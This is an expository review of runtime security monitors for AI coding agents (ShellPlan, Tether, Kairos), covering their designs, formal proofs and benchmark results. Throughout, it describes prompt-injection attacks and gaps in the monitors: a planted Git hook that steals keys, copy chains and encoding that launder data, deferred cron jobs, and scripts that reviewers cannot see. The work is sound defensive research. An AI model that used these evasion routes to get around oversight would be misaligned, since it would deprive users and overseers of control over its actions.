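Proofs cover part of the verifiable requirement in this design. Li proves that ShellPlan starts only the programs in the approved plan, apart from a few fixed read-only checks of its own. A second theorem limits which files those programs can write and which further programs they can start. It applies only when every program in the plan has a specification, and it assumes that the programs behave as specified. Li tested whether ShellPlan interprets 1,213 of the programs' options the same way the real programs do, and found no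 mismatches in the final version.

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. In a separate test of 90 runs with ten models, no attacks succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with 62 without a check and six with a language model as reviewer. The reviewer took about six seconds per task, while ShellPlan's median delay was 1.28 milliseconds.

Agents completed fewer harmless tasks with ShellPlan, 74 of 100 compared with 93 without any check. Forty of the tasks deliberately called for shell features that ShellPlan does not support, so the overall figure probably exaggerates the loss in normal use. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks, often after rewriting a command that ShellPlan had held back. The four smaller models were worse at recovering, and their total fell from 33 of 40 tasks to 18 with ShellPlan.

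Some agents' working habits also fit the restricted language badly. In recorded sessions from one group of agents, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In sessions from OpenHands, another coding agent, it accepted none of 108, because every command began by changing to the project folder, which ShellPlan does not support.

### Scripts and ordinary workspace writes

ShellPlan does not predict what build.sh will do. It leaves decisions about shells and other interpreters to the user, and it will not start a program stored in the workspace. The user still sees the name of a script and has to decide whether to run it.

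A developer can write a policy that allows programs such as make, which builds a project, or pytest, which runs its tests. Both execute code from the project, so Li excludes them from the theorem about files and further programs. In one test on recorded sessions, the policy allowed pytest but not writes to the workspace. Of 398 approved commands, 44 had effects beyond what the policy allowed, all of them pytest runs. The 348 commands that used only specified utilities had no such effects, apart from routine updates to Git's index.

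Ordinary writes raise the same difficulty, because a coding agent has to change files. When Li allowed writing in the workspace, ShellPlan blocked all eight attempts to change Git's own files but let through 2 of 20 changes to ordinary files, or 4 under a looser policy. The rules allowed those changes, but a file changed this way could be a test that pytest will run or a script that cron already has scheduled. ShellPlan cannot check the scheduled script when it runs, because cron does not send its commands through ShellPlan.

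Li found a similar gap in Codex itself. When Codex started in an untrusted project, Codex's routine Git command ran a program named in the project's configuration. The program ran outside the sandbox, before the model had proposed any commands. Isolating the Git directory that Codex used at start-up prevented this. ShellPlan could not have prevented it, because it checks only the commands that the model proposes.

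## Tether: running a command on a copy before deciding

ShellPlan leaves build.sh to the user because the command's text doesn't reveal what the script will do. Tether first runs the script on a copy of the user's files, then decides whether to keep the results. Sistla and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, published Tether in November 2026. A trace of a run on 15 May would show build.sh replacing the files in the team's shared folder, and a trace from 1 June would show it emptying the cache. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this check, because Tether examines only one run, not every possible run.

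Checking a command's effects makes sense given how agents go wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that examined the text of a command rather than its effect.

### From a command to a decision

Tether uses OverlayFS, a Linux file system that puts an empty writable layer on top of the real files, so it doesn't have to duplicate the whole disk. When a command reads a file, OverlayFS looks in the writable layer first and then in the real files. When the command changes a file, OverlayFS saves the new version in the writable layer, and when the command deletes a file, OverlayFS adds a marker there that hides the original. This technique, known as copy-on-write, lets the command work as if it had the real disk while the real files stay the same.

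Tether takes this part from try, a tool for inspecting a command's effects before accepting them, which Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues built in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (2026). Five ChatGPT-written scripts took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long under try as when run directly. Lamprou and colleagues designed try to protect against accidents and explicitly excluded complete mediation against hostile programs from its aims. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the agent, so Tether needs more than the file layer.

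While the command runs, Tether traces its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. The trace includes child processes, so it covers a shell command that a Python script runs.

Tether can hold file changes in the upper layer, but it cannot recall a web request that has left the machine. It therefore routes outgoing traffic through a local proxy, which holds each request while Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which runs an agent's possible next steps in advance on similar file layers, blocks network sends before execution. Holding requests is more useful than blocking them when a command must download a library before compiling. However, if a command makes a permitted request and then breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot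 undo the request.

A trace may contain thousands of system calls, which Tether reduces to eleven kinds of abstract action, such as read, write, copy, delete and upload. System calls do not show how a program used the data it read. If a process reads a.txt and later writes b.txt, Tether therefore conservatively records a copy from a.txt to b.txt, even if the text written is unrelated to the text read.

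Tether then checks the actions against a policy, in which one refusal overrides any number of permissions. If every action passes, Tether moves the changes from the upper layer to the real disk. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

This order avoids a problem that affected cron and the command checkers. Tether keeps the results of the run it checked instead of running the command again, so a later change in the date or the settings file cannot make the outcome differ from what was approved. The real files can still change in the meantime. When try applies its results, its version of a file replaces the real one, so the user could lose an edit saved to that file while the command was running, unless something detected the conflict.

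### Labels on files and on the agent's context

Tether's policy needs to take account of what happened earlier, because uploading a file may be harmless on Monday and a leak on Tuesday. Tether keeps this history in a state with three parts:

S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩

P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator. σ gives the label of each file and network address. T, the context taint, is the label of the information that has entered the model's working memory.

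A label in the experiments has two components. One measures secrecy, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and the other is either Trusted or Untrusted. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more restrictive value of each component, so Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive. Three rules do most of the work:

- **Read file r:** T becomes T ⊔ σ(r)
- **Write file r:** σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T
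- **Copy file s to d:** σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

Here loc(d) is a label on the folder that contains d. The read rule raises the context taint because the model now has the file's contents. The write rule raises the file's label because the model may have put any of that information into the file.

Copying a sensitive file to another folder doesn't change T, because the model never receives the contents, and the agent can still go online afterwards. If the agent prints the file, the contents enter the model's input and T rises to Sensitive. The experimental policy then blocks the agent from sending anything to outside hosts. None of Tether's actions lowers T. Sistla and colleagues left out an action for lowering labels because their policy did not need one, and say it would be easy to add.

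A single label for everything the model has read is crude. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues that one label per session is sound but makes this kind of control impractical for interactive agents. It proposes labelling individual items of memory instead, but acknowledges that hostile text might disguise an item's source and get it too low a label. Tether labels files separately, because system calls give some evidence of their source, but uses one label for the model's context, because it is hard to tell which input influenced an output.

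Labels also miss some leaks. *Filament* (2026), which applies Dorothy Denning's model of information flow to the Rust language, distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program writes secret data somewhere, from implicit flows, in which the secret determines which instructions run. For example, a script might create an empty file only if a password starts with a certain letter. If the file never appears, that also reveals something about the password, even though the script made no system call to create it. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot guarantee control of implicit flows, because that would require comparing several possible runs.

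### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the labels with an agent that may read a company's server inventory but must not send it outside. The agent may also upload a status report to GitHub. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public, and a simplified policy allows the upload of file s only if

σ(s) ⊑ Public

where ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". The agent proposes three commands:

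| Command | Abstract action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload the report to GitHub | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy the inventory to the report | Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report | Upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Refused |

The two uploads use the same command, so a checker that examines only the text must treat them alike. The copy is legitimate because the policy lets the agent use the inventory locally. Tether refuses the last command because the copy changed the report's label.

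The agent could copy the inventory to a temporary file and then copy that file over the report. The label would follow the data through both copies, and the same rule would block the upload. If the agent instead replaced the report with a public template, the report would become Public again.

A monitor can also look for the leak in a log of past events. Amazon's Dogwood does this, but Sistla and colleagues point out that its rules have to describe each chain of copies separately. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes

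m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three ways to copy and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies still gets through. Dogwood's rules also look back only 24 hours by default, so an agent that uploaded the report two days after the copy would escape them. Tether's labels have no time limit.

### Scripts the agent wrote earlier

If an agent writes a script on Monday and runs it as an ordinary command on Tuesday, Tether traces Tuesday's run, including anything the script starts. It therefore does not matter that Monday's check covered only the writing of a text file.

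Tether also records two names with each change to a file. The actor is the program that made the system call, and the origin is the script or program that started the actor. A policy can use both names, so an administrator might let a package installer update a program folder when an approved maintenance script starts it, but not when the agent's own script does. The installer makes the same system calls either way, so a policy that used only the actor's name could not distinguish the two cases. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem, because its own permissions did not show on whose behalf it was writing.

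The experimental policy has a rule of this kind for certain program folders. It requires an approved actor, an approved origin and a context free of sensitive or untrusted data. But the names do not identify who wrote the script. If the agent can edit an approved script, it can change what the script does without changing its name, so the policy must also protect the approved scripts.

File labels help track authorship. If the agent writes a script after reading a web page labelled Untrusted, the script becomes Untrusted too. An interpreter must read the script to run it, so Tether counts the script as one of the process's sources and passes its label to the files the process writes. This works only if someone has labelled the web page. In the experiments, anything without a specific label counts as Public and Trusted, whereas *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* treats unlabelled material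 as untrusted. Tether's default causes fewer false alarms but requires the administrator to think of every dangerous source.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule cannot undo a refusal, that no other rule can bypass a policy marked as required, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the state unchanged.

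They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, none ever enters its context. Part of the argument is that only reading a file or receiving data from the network can change T, and the policy blocks both when the source is Secret. So if T is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards. The same reasoning applies to each later action, so the result holds for a run of any length.

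A language model wrote these proofs, which doesn't weaken them because Lean checks every step and rejects any proof with an error. People still have to decide whether the theorem expresses what they want.

The proofs are about sequences of abstract actions, so they assume that Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. If the tracer missed some way of copying a file, the copy would have too low a label and Tether might allow an upload it should refuse. The guarantees also depend on the kernel, the file layer, the network proxy and Lean. Tether's policy therefore meets Anderson's verifiability requirement much better than the software underneath it does.

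Sistla and colleagues had to rely partly on testing to check Tether. They generated random sequences of file operations, carried them out by many different methods, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, attack Tether on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed faults such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. A second model discarded any attack outside Tether's scope, so the final figure doesn't cover those.

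### Results on recorded runs

The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which contains system administration tasks, and LinuxArena, which contains software work in copies of production environments. In benign runs the agent did only its assigned task, while in adversarial runs it also pursued a harmful side task. Sistla and colleagues used the same rules throughout. They set the labels and permitted hosts from each main task's description, without using information about the side tasks.

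Tether blocked all 344 adversarial runs within its scope, 199 from MonitoringBenchHonest and 145 from LinuxArena. It also blocked 5 of 218 benign runs on MonitoringBenchHonest (2.3 per cent) and 69 of 1,372 on LinuxArena (5.0 per cent).

Of these 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not requested, and seven involved hosts that the task had not declared. Many users would probably want to know about such actions, and Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could prompt the user instead of refusing. The other 17 are harder to fix. A search of the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then has to treat them all as read by the agent.

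If the 344 runs were independent, the perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the 199 runs from MonitoringBenchHonest share only four side tasks, so the true rate could be higher. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by trying successive versions on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. And because the runs were recordings, the agent could not respond to a refusal, so they don't show how often a false alarm would have stopped it from finishing its task.

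When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether's overall false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent would mean about 47 false alarms for each attack it stopped.

### Auto Mode on the same runs

Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project skip this review, while shell commands normally go through it. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach the reviewer directly.

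Sistla and colleagues ran Auto Mode on the same recordings, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. One configuration used Auto Mode's default rules, and the other added Tether's policy and labels as text. Each cell below gives the share of adversarial runs blocked, then the share of benign runs blocked.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% / 2.3% | 100% / 5.0% | 100% / 4.7% |
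| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% / 35.3% | 97.9% / 5.7% | 91.6% / 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% / 14.7% | 98.6% / 1.7% | 89.2% / 3.5% |

On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether and missed two attacks. It did much worse on MonitoringBenchHonest. Sistla and colleagues also found that it could give different verdicts on the same run.

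Neither configuration detected attacks hidden inside scripts. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to evaluate the contents of a file that the agent writes and then runs, but the reviewer needs the script's text to do this. If the script was already in the project or was downloaded, the record of the agent's actions may contain only its name. Tether does not need the text because it traces what the script does.

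The comparison favours Tether in one respect, since it includes only runs that Tether can model. Anthropic's own figures are also not directly comparable. It reports false alarms on 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions, but a run contains many actions. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 25 reviewed actions would be

1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5%

which is close to the 9.7 per cent for whole runs. Anthropic also found that Auto Mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised.

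For most users, the alternative to Auto Mode is approving commands themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their permission prompts. They caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while Auto Mode caught 89 per cent. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is very large.

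### Background jobs

Tether stops tracing when the foreground command ends. If the command leaves other processes running, Tether pauses them and then resumes or terminates them according to the policy. Tether no longer traces them once they resume, so Sistla and colleagues also tested a stricter policy that blocks cron jobs, background services and other work that outlasts the command. It also blocks database operations, because Tether does not model what happens inside a database.

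Under this policy, the cleaning script from the scheduling example could run at 14:00, and Tether would record which backups it deleted. At 14:01, Tether would either refuse to schedule the script or ask the user to approve it. If the user agreed, the script would run at 02:00 without a file layer, a trace or any labels, and delete the tax records as before. Auto Mode's default rules also block cron jobs, but its reviewer can consider that the user asked for nightly cleaning.

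Refusing new jobs doesn't stop an agent from changing the scripts that existing jobs run. If an agent edits the cleaning script after cron has scheduled it, Tether commits the edit as an ordinary workspace write, and cron runs the new version without checking Tether's labels.

Tether makes this worse by applying changes to the real disk after each command. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes until the user commits them, so a scheduler working on the original files would not run the altered script before then. The user may have a long list of changes to review before deciding. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. The changes from the other three stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them.

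*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) puts both processes and files in the isolated copy, so a background process belongs to the same branch as the files it changes. This could help with a test server that an agent starts and soon abandons. It is less suited to a job that should run every night for years, because someone must eventually accept the branch.

Sistla and colleagues suggest tracing the whole container with eBPF so that Tether could follow background processes. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) already uses eBPF to label processes and files and to block forbidden actions, such as a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. It added 1.9 per cent to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4 per cent to builds of the Linux kernel. ActPlane enforces its rules on the agent and its descendant processes, so the rules don't cover a job that cron starts.

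A mark on the file can cross that boundary. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks each file that an agent's process writes, and any process that later reads the file receives the mark. A shell that cron starts at 02:00 would therefore get the mark when it read the cleaning script. The overhead was 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. Agent-Warden only observes, so it could help the user find out in the morning what had deleted the tax records, but it could not have prevented the deletion.

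Agent-Warden's marks may also spread too far. When a marked process ends, Agent-Warden marks the process that started it, and a marked process passes the mark to everything it starts. One job written by an agent could therefore cause cron and every job cron starts afterwards to be marked. A monitor that blocked marked processes would need a narrower rule.

### Excluded runs and harmful code in permitted files

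Sistla and colleagues left out runs that needed services they could not imitate and runs they could not replay in full. The runs they could not replay include attacks that the benchmark triggers only after the agent has finished, which are a form of deferred execution. From the remaining runs, they kept those in which every action ran in the foreground and was one Tether could model.

They then examined how much of the rest Tether could at least intercept. They concluded that 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. The stricter policy could intercept a further 36.3 and 71.5 per cent, respectively, because those runs use background processes or databases. The paper does not make clear whether these percentages are of all the runs that could be replayed or only of those outside the main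 test. Interception means only that Tether detects the background process or database connection, and it cannot tell a harmful use from a harmless one.

Harmful code in a permitted file is the clearest case that requires judging content. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a website's login page faster, and the agent removes the password check. Tether records that the agent read a source file and wrote a new version, just as it would for a correct change. Nothing is wrong with the labels, and the task allows edits to that file. The harm begins when the website runs the new code, perhaps weeks later on another machine.

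Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted language model that would read such changes and predict the abstract actions they will lead to. Tether could then apply its policy to these predictions, but its guarantees would depend on their being correct.

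## Kairos: holding a change until its consequences appear

Tether decides whether to keep or discard a command's changes when the command ends. If one command writes a script and a later one runs it, Tether has to decide on the script before anyone can see what it does. *Kairos*, published by Kristoffer Hempel and colleagues in October 2026, describes a monitor that can wait longer before deciding.

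The paper's example is a pre-commit hook, which Git runs before each commit. An agent is setting up a repository for a developer, Alice, and reads a guide by an outsider, Eve, with instructions to install such a hook. Many projects use these hooks to check code style, so a monitor that blocked every hook from an outside guide would break legitimate setups. But if it allowed them all, harmful code could end up in the repository and stay there even if another check stopped its first attempt at harm.

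Kairos puts the hook in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue there. When the agent commits its work, Git runs the hook, which tries to send Alice's private key off the machine. Kairos blocks the request. With this evidence of what the hook does, a reviewer tells Kairos to discard the hook, so it never reaches Alice's real project.

### One boundary for tools and scripts

Kairos runs the unmodified agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Three channels lead out of the virtual machine: one for operations on the project folder, one for network traffic, and a terminal through which the user gives the task and receives the answer. The monitor runs on the host computer, at the other end of these channels.

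From there, Kairos cannot tell whether a file write came from the agent's editing tool or from a Python script that the agent wrote ten minutes earlier, and it doesn't need to. It records both as the same kind of event:

e = (channel, direction, operation, object, value)

For the hook, these are the file channel, outward, a write, the hook's path and the hook's text. The events so far make up the trace σ. For each new effect eᵢ that would reach the outside world, Kairos computes

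δ(σᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

so its decision can depend on everything that crossed the boundary before. ARM, the proxy between a model and its tools, also kept a history, but only of tool calls.

Kairos does not mediate access to the virtual machine's own disk, which holds the agent's tools and credentials. A change to that disk can affect the outside world only through a later file operation or network request, which Kairos does check.

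### Who decides

The operator who deploys Kairos writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties that may receive it. Kairos applies three tests in order:

1. No explicit rule may forbid the effect. If one does, Kairos refuses it.
2. The values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command to run, must come from a trusted source. Other content need not, because a summary of an email naturally contains the email's text.
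3. The destination must have clearance for the data.

Kairos releases an effect that passes all three tests. If the effect passes the first but fails either of the others, Kairos defers it. The hook fails the second test because its text comes from Eve's guide.

A "decision oracle" then decides on deferred effects. The oracle is a separate language model by default, but a person or another policy program can take its place. It receives the user's task, the policy, the trace and the origin of each value in question. Hempel and colleagues describe the origin in words (for example, that a value came from a certain file and not from the user) because a language model treats a label such as "untrusted" as a verdict. The oracle can release or refuse only what the policy deferred, and it cannot reverse a refusal. If the oracle fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the effect.

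In the hook example, the policy can refuse the upload outright only if the operator wrote a rule against it. Without that rule, Kairos would defer the upload too, and the oracle would have to recognise it as theft.

### Working ahead on held changes

Kairos holds file changes in a writable layer over the real project, much as Tether does. Network requests are harder to hold because the agent may be waiting for a reply. If the reply would only confirm success, Kairos can give the agent a stand-in reply and hold the real request. If the agent needs the real reply, such as the text of a web page, the oracle has to decide before Kairos sends the request. The prototype assumes that the agent needs the reply to any request that fetches content, but not to one that changes something.

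Meanwhile, the agent works on a state that Kairos may later discard, a technique called speculative execution. *AOSpec* (2026) uses speculation to make agents faster and excludes effects that it cannot isolate. Kairos uses it to collect evidence, which requires the agent to keep working, because a paused agent would never make the commit that runs Eve's hook. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also has an operation called "defer", but it pauses the agent until a condition holds or a deadline passes.

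If the oracle refuses a held change, Kairos discards it and notifies the agent. The notice matters because Kairos cannot roll back the model's context, which may still contain a success message for the discarded change.

The prototype can hold only one group of changes at a time, because its file system has a single writable layer. Before it can hold another effect, the oracle must settle the current group. The oracle must also decide when a request would change something outside the machine and when the task ends. The hook example could therefore fail if Eve's guide contained a second doubtful step between installing the hook and the first commit, because the oracle would have to decide about the hook before Git had run it.

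### Monitors that stop and monitors that edit

The case for deferral rests on a theory of what monitors can enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the policy. These monitors cannot see future steps. Schneider showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. If an execution σ violates a safety property P, then some opening part of it, σ[..i], is already beyond repair:

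¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: ¬P(σ[..i] τ)

Here τ is any continuation. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Once a program has read a file and then sent a message, nothing it does later can make the run acceptable. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

A sensible policy for the hook has a different form. Suppose a hook from an outside guide may stay in the project only if it has run without doing anything forbidden. Let W be the writing of the hook and C a clean run. Then

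P(W) is false, but P(W; C) is true

so a run that breaks the policy at first can satisfy it later, and P is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program must stop it at W, because the program might end before C. It therefore loses every legitimate hook as well.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it later. Their example is a market in which customers must pay for the apples they take, in either order. When a customer takes apples first, a monitor that can only stop the customer must either risk theft by letting them continue or risk preventing a payment that was about to happen. An edit automaton suppresses the taking, waits for the payment, and then outputs both actions together. If the customer does something else instead of paying, the automaton issues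 a warning and discards the suppressed action.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that end, an edit automaton can enforce any property that a computer can evaluate on a single run. The automaton suppresses actions until the run so far satisfies the property, then outputs them. If the run ends without satisfying the property, the automaton outputs only the longest opening part that satisfied it. This extra power depends on delay. If the automaton must output each action of a valid run before considering the next, and the program may act in any order, it can enforce only safety properties.

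Deferral in Kairos follows the same pattern, suppressing W, waiting for C, and then inserting W. The theorem assumes an exact test for P, but Kairos uses a language model's judgement instead, so the theorem does not show that Kairos makes the right decision.

The theory also assumes that the program never waits for a result. Ligatti and Reddy point out that this excludes even a program that reads a value and prints it, and they call unlimited postponement "normally unrealistic". They proposed a model in which the monitor must respond to each action before it receives the next. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) showed that such monitors are weaker than edit automata but still enforce more than safety properties. Ligatti and Reddy wondered whether a model between the two was possible, and how its monitor would detect that the program was waiting. Kairos is roughly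 such a monitor, and its rule about types of request is a practical way to guess when the program is waiting.

An agent that ran indefinitely and kept starting new doubtful changes would also leave a monitor with no safe point at which to release them. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described this problem in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, using programs that open and close resources without end under a policy that each opened resource must eventually close. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the last, the run so far never satisfies the policy, so the monitor can never safely release anything. Kairos avoids endless waiting by forcing a decision, sometimes before it has the evidence.

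### Guaranteed confinement and fallible authorization

Hempel and colleagues distinguish two things a monitor should provide. One is confinement, which means that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold whatever the agent does and however badly the oracle judges. They assume that there is no other channel out of the virtual machine, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model's provider, whose traffic Kairos lets through, does not help the attacker.

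Authorization means releasing the right effects, and Kairos does not guarantee that. It cannot observe how the model turns input into output, so it compares values at the boundary. The prototype treats a value as trusted if it equals one from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. It treats outgoing data as sensitive if the data contains a piece of text from a sensitive source.

The two comparisons fail in different ways. If the agent rewrites a trusted date in another format, Kairos no longer recognises it and defers a harmless action. If the agent encodes a password before sending it to a party that the policy names, Kairos may fail to detect that the data is sensitive and so release it. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may follow hostile instructions fully but does not deliberately disguise where data came from. If an agent does disguise it, confinement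 is the only protection left.

Kairos also loses track of sensitive data if the agent moves it to another file before reading it. Tether's labels would follow the data to the new file, because Tether traces the system calls inside the agent's environment. Kairos could safely treat everything the agent sends as derived from everything the agent has read, but then Kairos would defer almost every action after the first untrusted page.

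### Results on three benchmarks

Hempel and colleagues used three benchmarks to test Kairos against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases and 97 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office applications. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 560 attack cases and 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent discovers what to do as it works. The third benchmark, from Ma, Li and colleagues' *AutoDojo* (2026), adapts its attacks to the defence.

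The other defences in the comparison work inside the agent's software or prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after untrusted text, and the injection detector is a classifier that screens that text. Progent restricts tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL generates a program from the task and runs it under rules about where data may go. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

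| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 / 82.7 | 37.8 / 53.3 | 52.4 / 66.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6 / 87.6 | 31.2 / 63.3 | 36.3 / 59.6 |
| Injection detector | 9.5 / 40.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 | 15.4 / 47.4 |
| Progent | 11.5 / 78.2 | 1.7 / 6.7 | 7.7 / 63.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 / 38.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Kairos | 2.7 / 85.1 | 1.7 / 51.7 | 8.8 / 65.3 |

Kairos gives the best combination of security and completed work on all three benchmarks, though its lead over Progent on AutoDojo is small. Its benign score on AgentDojo is slightly higher than the undefended agent's, but the gap is two or three tasks, and the researchers ran each configuration once. On AgentDyn and AutoDojo, the figures for the other defences come from the benchmarks' own publications.

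The agent was GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the other two benchmarks. Kairos also reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 28.3 to 1.3 per cent with Qwen3.6-35B, and from 32.3 to 2.4 per cent with Llama-3.3-70B. Newer models may need less protection from these attacks. *AgentDyn* describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest frontier models.

Holding changes makes agents less likely to finish longer tasks. Under AgentDyn's attacks, agents completed 37.1 per cent of tasks with Kairos and 55.5 per cent without a defence. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept only 62 per cent. Later steps often needed the real result of an effect that Kairos was holding. Each oracle approval also covers only one effect, so an agent that uses the same outside value five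 times may face five decisions.

AutoDojo's attacker is a language model that uses the results of earlier injections to guess why some worked and to write a new one. It had six rounds against Kairos and could see only whether each attack succeeded. Kairos's design assumes a stronger attacker, who knows the policy and the oracle and so could do better than 8.8 per cent. The attacks that got through targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. They succeeded because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness across the defences they tested. Eve can also exploit it through her guide if Alice asks the agent to set up the repository as the guide describes.

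The researchers also tested a strict version of Kairos that refuses everything the policy would defer. Attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of AgentDojo's benign tasks. The written policy therefore provided nearly all the measured security, while deferral and the oracle together let the agent complete more benign tasks. Because the test removed both at once, it does not show how much waiting contributed. A version that consulted the oracle immediately might have done just as well on these tasks.

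The benchmarks could hardly have shown the benefit of waiting. Their tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the real boundary with an adapter that turned each tool call into an event. They acknowledge that none of the benchmarks includes an attack built from individually legitimate steps. The hook example illustrates the design, but no experiment measured how often Kairos would catch such a hook.

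On the real isolation mechanism, Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7 per cent in benign runs and 33.6 per cent under attack. The increase was modest because the policy released 83 per cent of benign effects without consulting the oracle. The oracle refused only one of the benign effects that reached it.

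### A job due next month

Eve's hook is exposed because the agent happens to commit before finishing its task. Suppose instead that on 10 March the agent follows an instruction in the guide to add a monthly clean-up job to the project. The agent writes a script and adds it to a schedule file, which a scheduler on Alice's machine reads from the project folder. The job is due on 1 April. Kairos defers the writes, and the agent finishes its task twenty minutes later.

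Kairos holds the job only until the task ends, when the oracle must approve or refuse it. The oracle can consider Alice's request, the script's text, the job's origin in an outside guide, and the agent's other actions, but it has no information about what the job does when it runs. If the oracle refuses, Alice may lose a job she wanted. If it approves, Kairos copies the files into the real project, and on 1 April the scheduler runs the script outside the microVM. Confinement still holds, because the monitor released the files before they became visible. But the run itself never passes through the monitor, so in Basin and colleagues' terms, Kairos can neither control nor observe it.

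A short calculation shows what waiting can contribute. Let h be the chance that a held change is harmful, and r the chance that a harmful change reveals itself before the session ends. If the session ends without any sign of trouble, the chance of harm is

h(1 − r) / (1 − hr)

With h at 10 per cent and r at 90 per cent, a quiet session reduces the chance of harm to 1.1 per cent. For the April job, r is zero, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. An attacker can also lower r for a hook by making it behave well at first, so one clean commit is weak evidence that the hook is safe if the attacker knows how Kairos works.

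Running the job early inside the microVM would provide some evidence of what it will do. But Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor cannot safely postpone an action whose effect depends on the time, because the action may behave differently later. Moving the virtual machine's clock to 1 April would account for the date but not for files that change before then. The test would also miss effects on files outside the microVM. The cleaning script in the scheduling example deleted tax records from the user's home folder, but a microVM that contains only the project would not reveal this because the records would not be there.

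Holding the files until April would be worse. Kairos settles a group of changes together, so Alice might have to wait three weeks for the rest of the agent's work. The wait would also produce no evidence, because the scheduler reads the real project and wouldn't find the job there.

If the agent had scheduled the job with cron inside the microVM, the cron entry would be on the microVM's own disk, which Kairos does not mediate. Kairos would still check the job's file changes and network requests on 1 April, but only if the same microVM and its monitor were still running.

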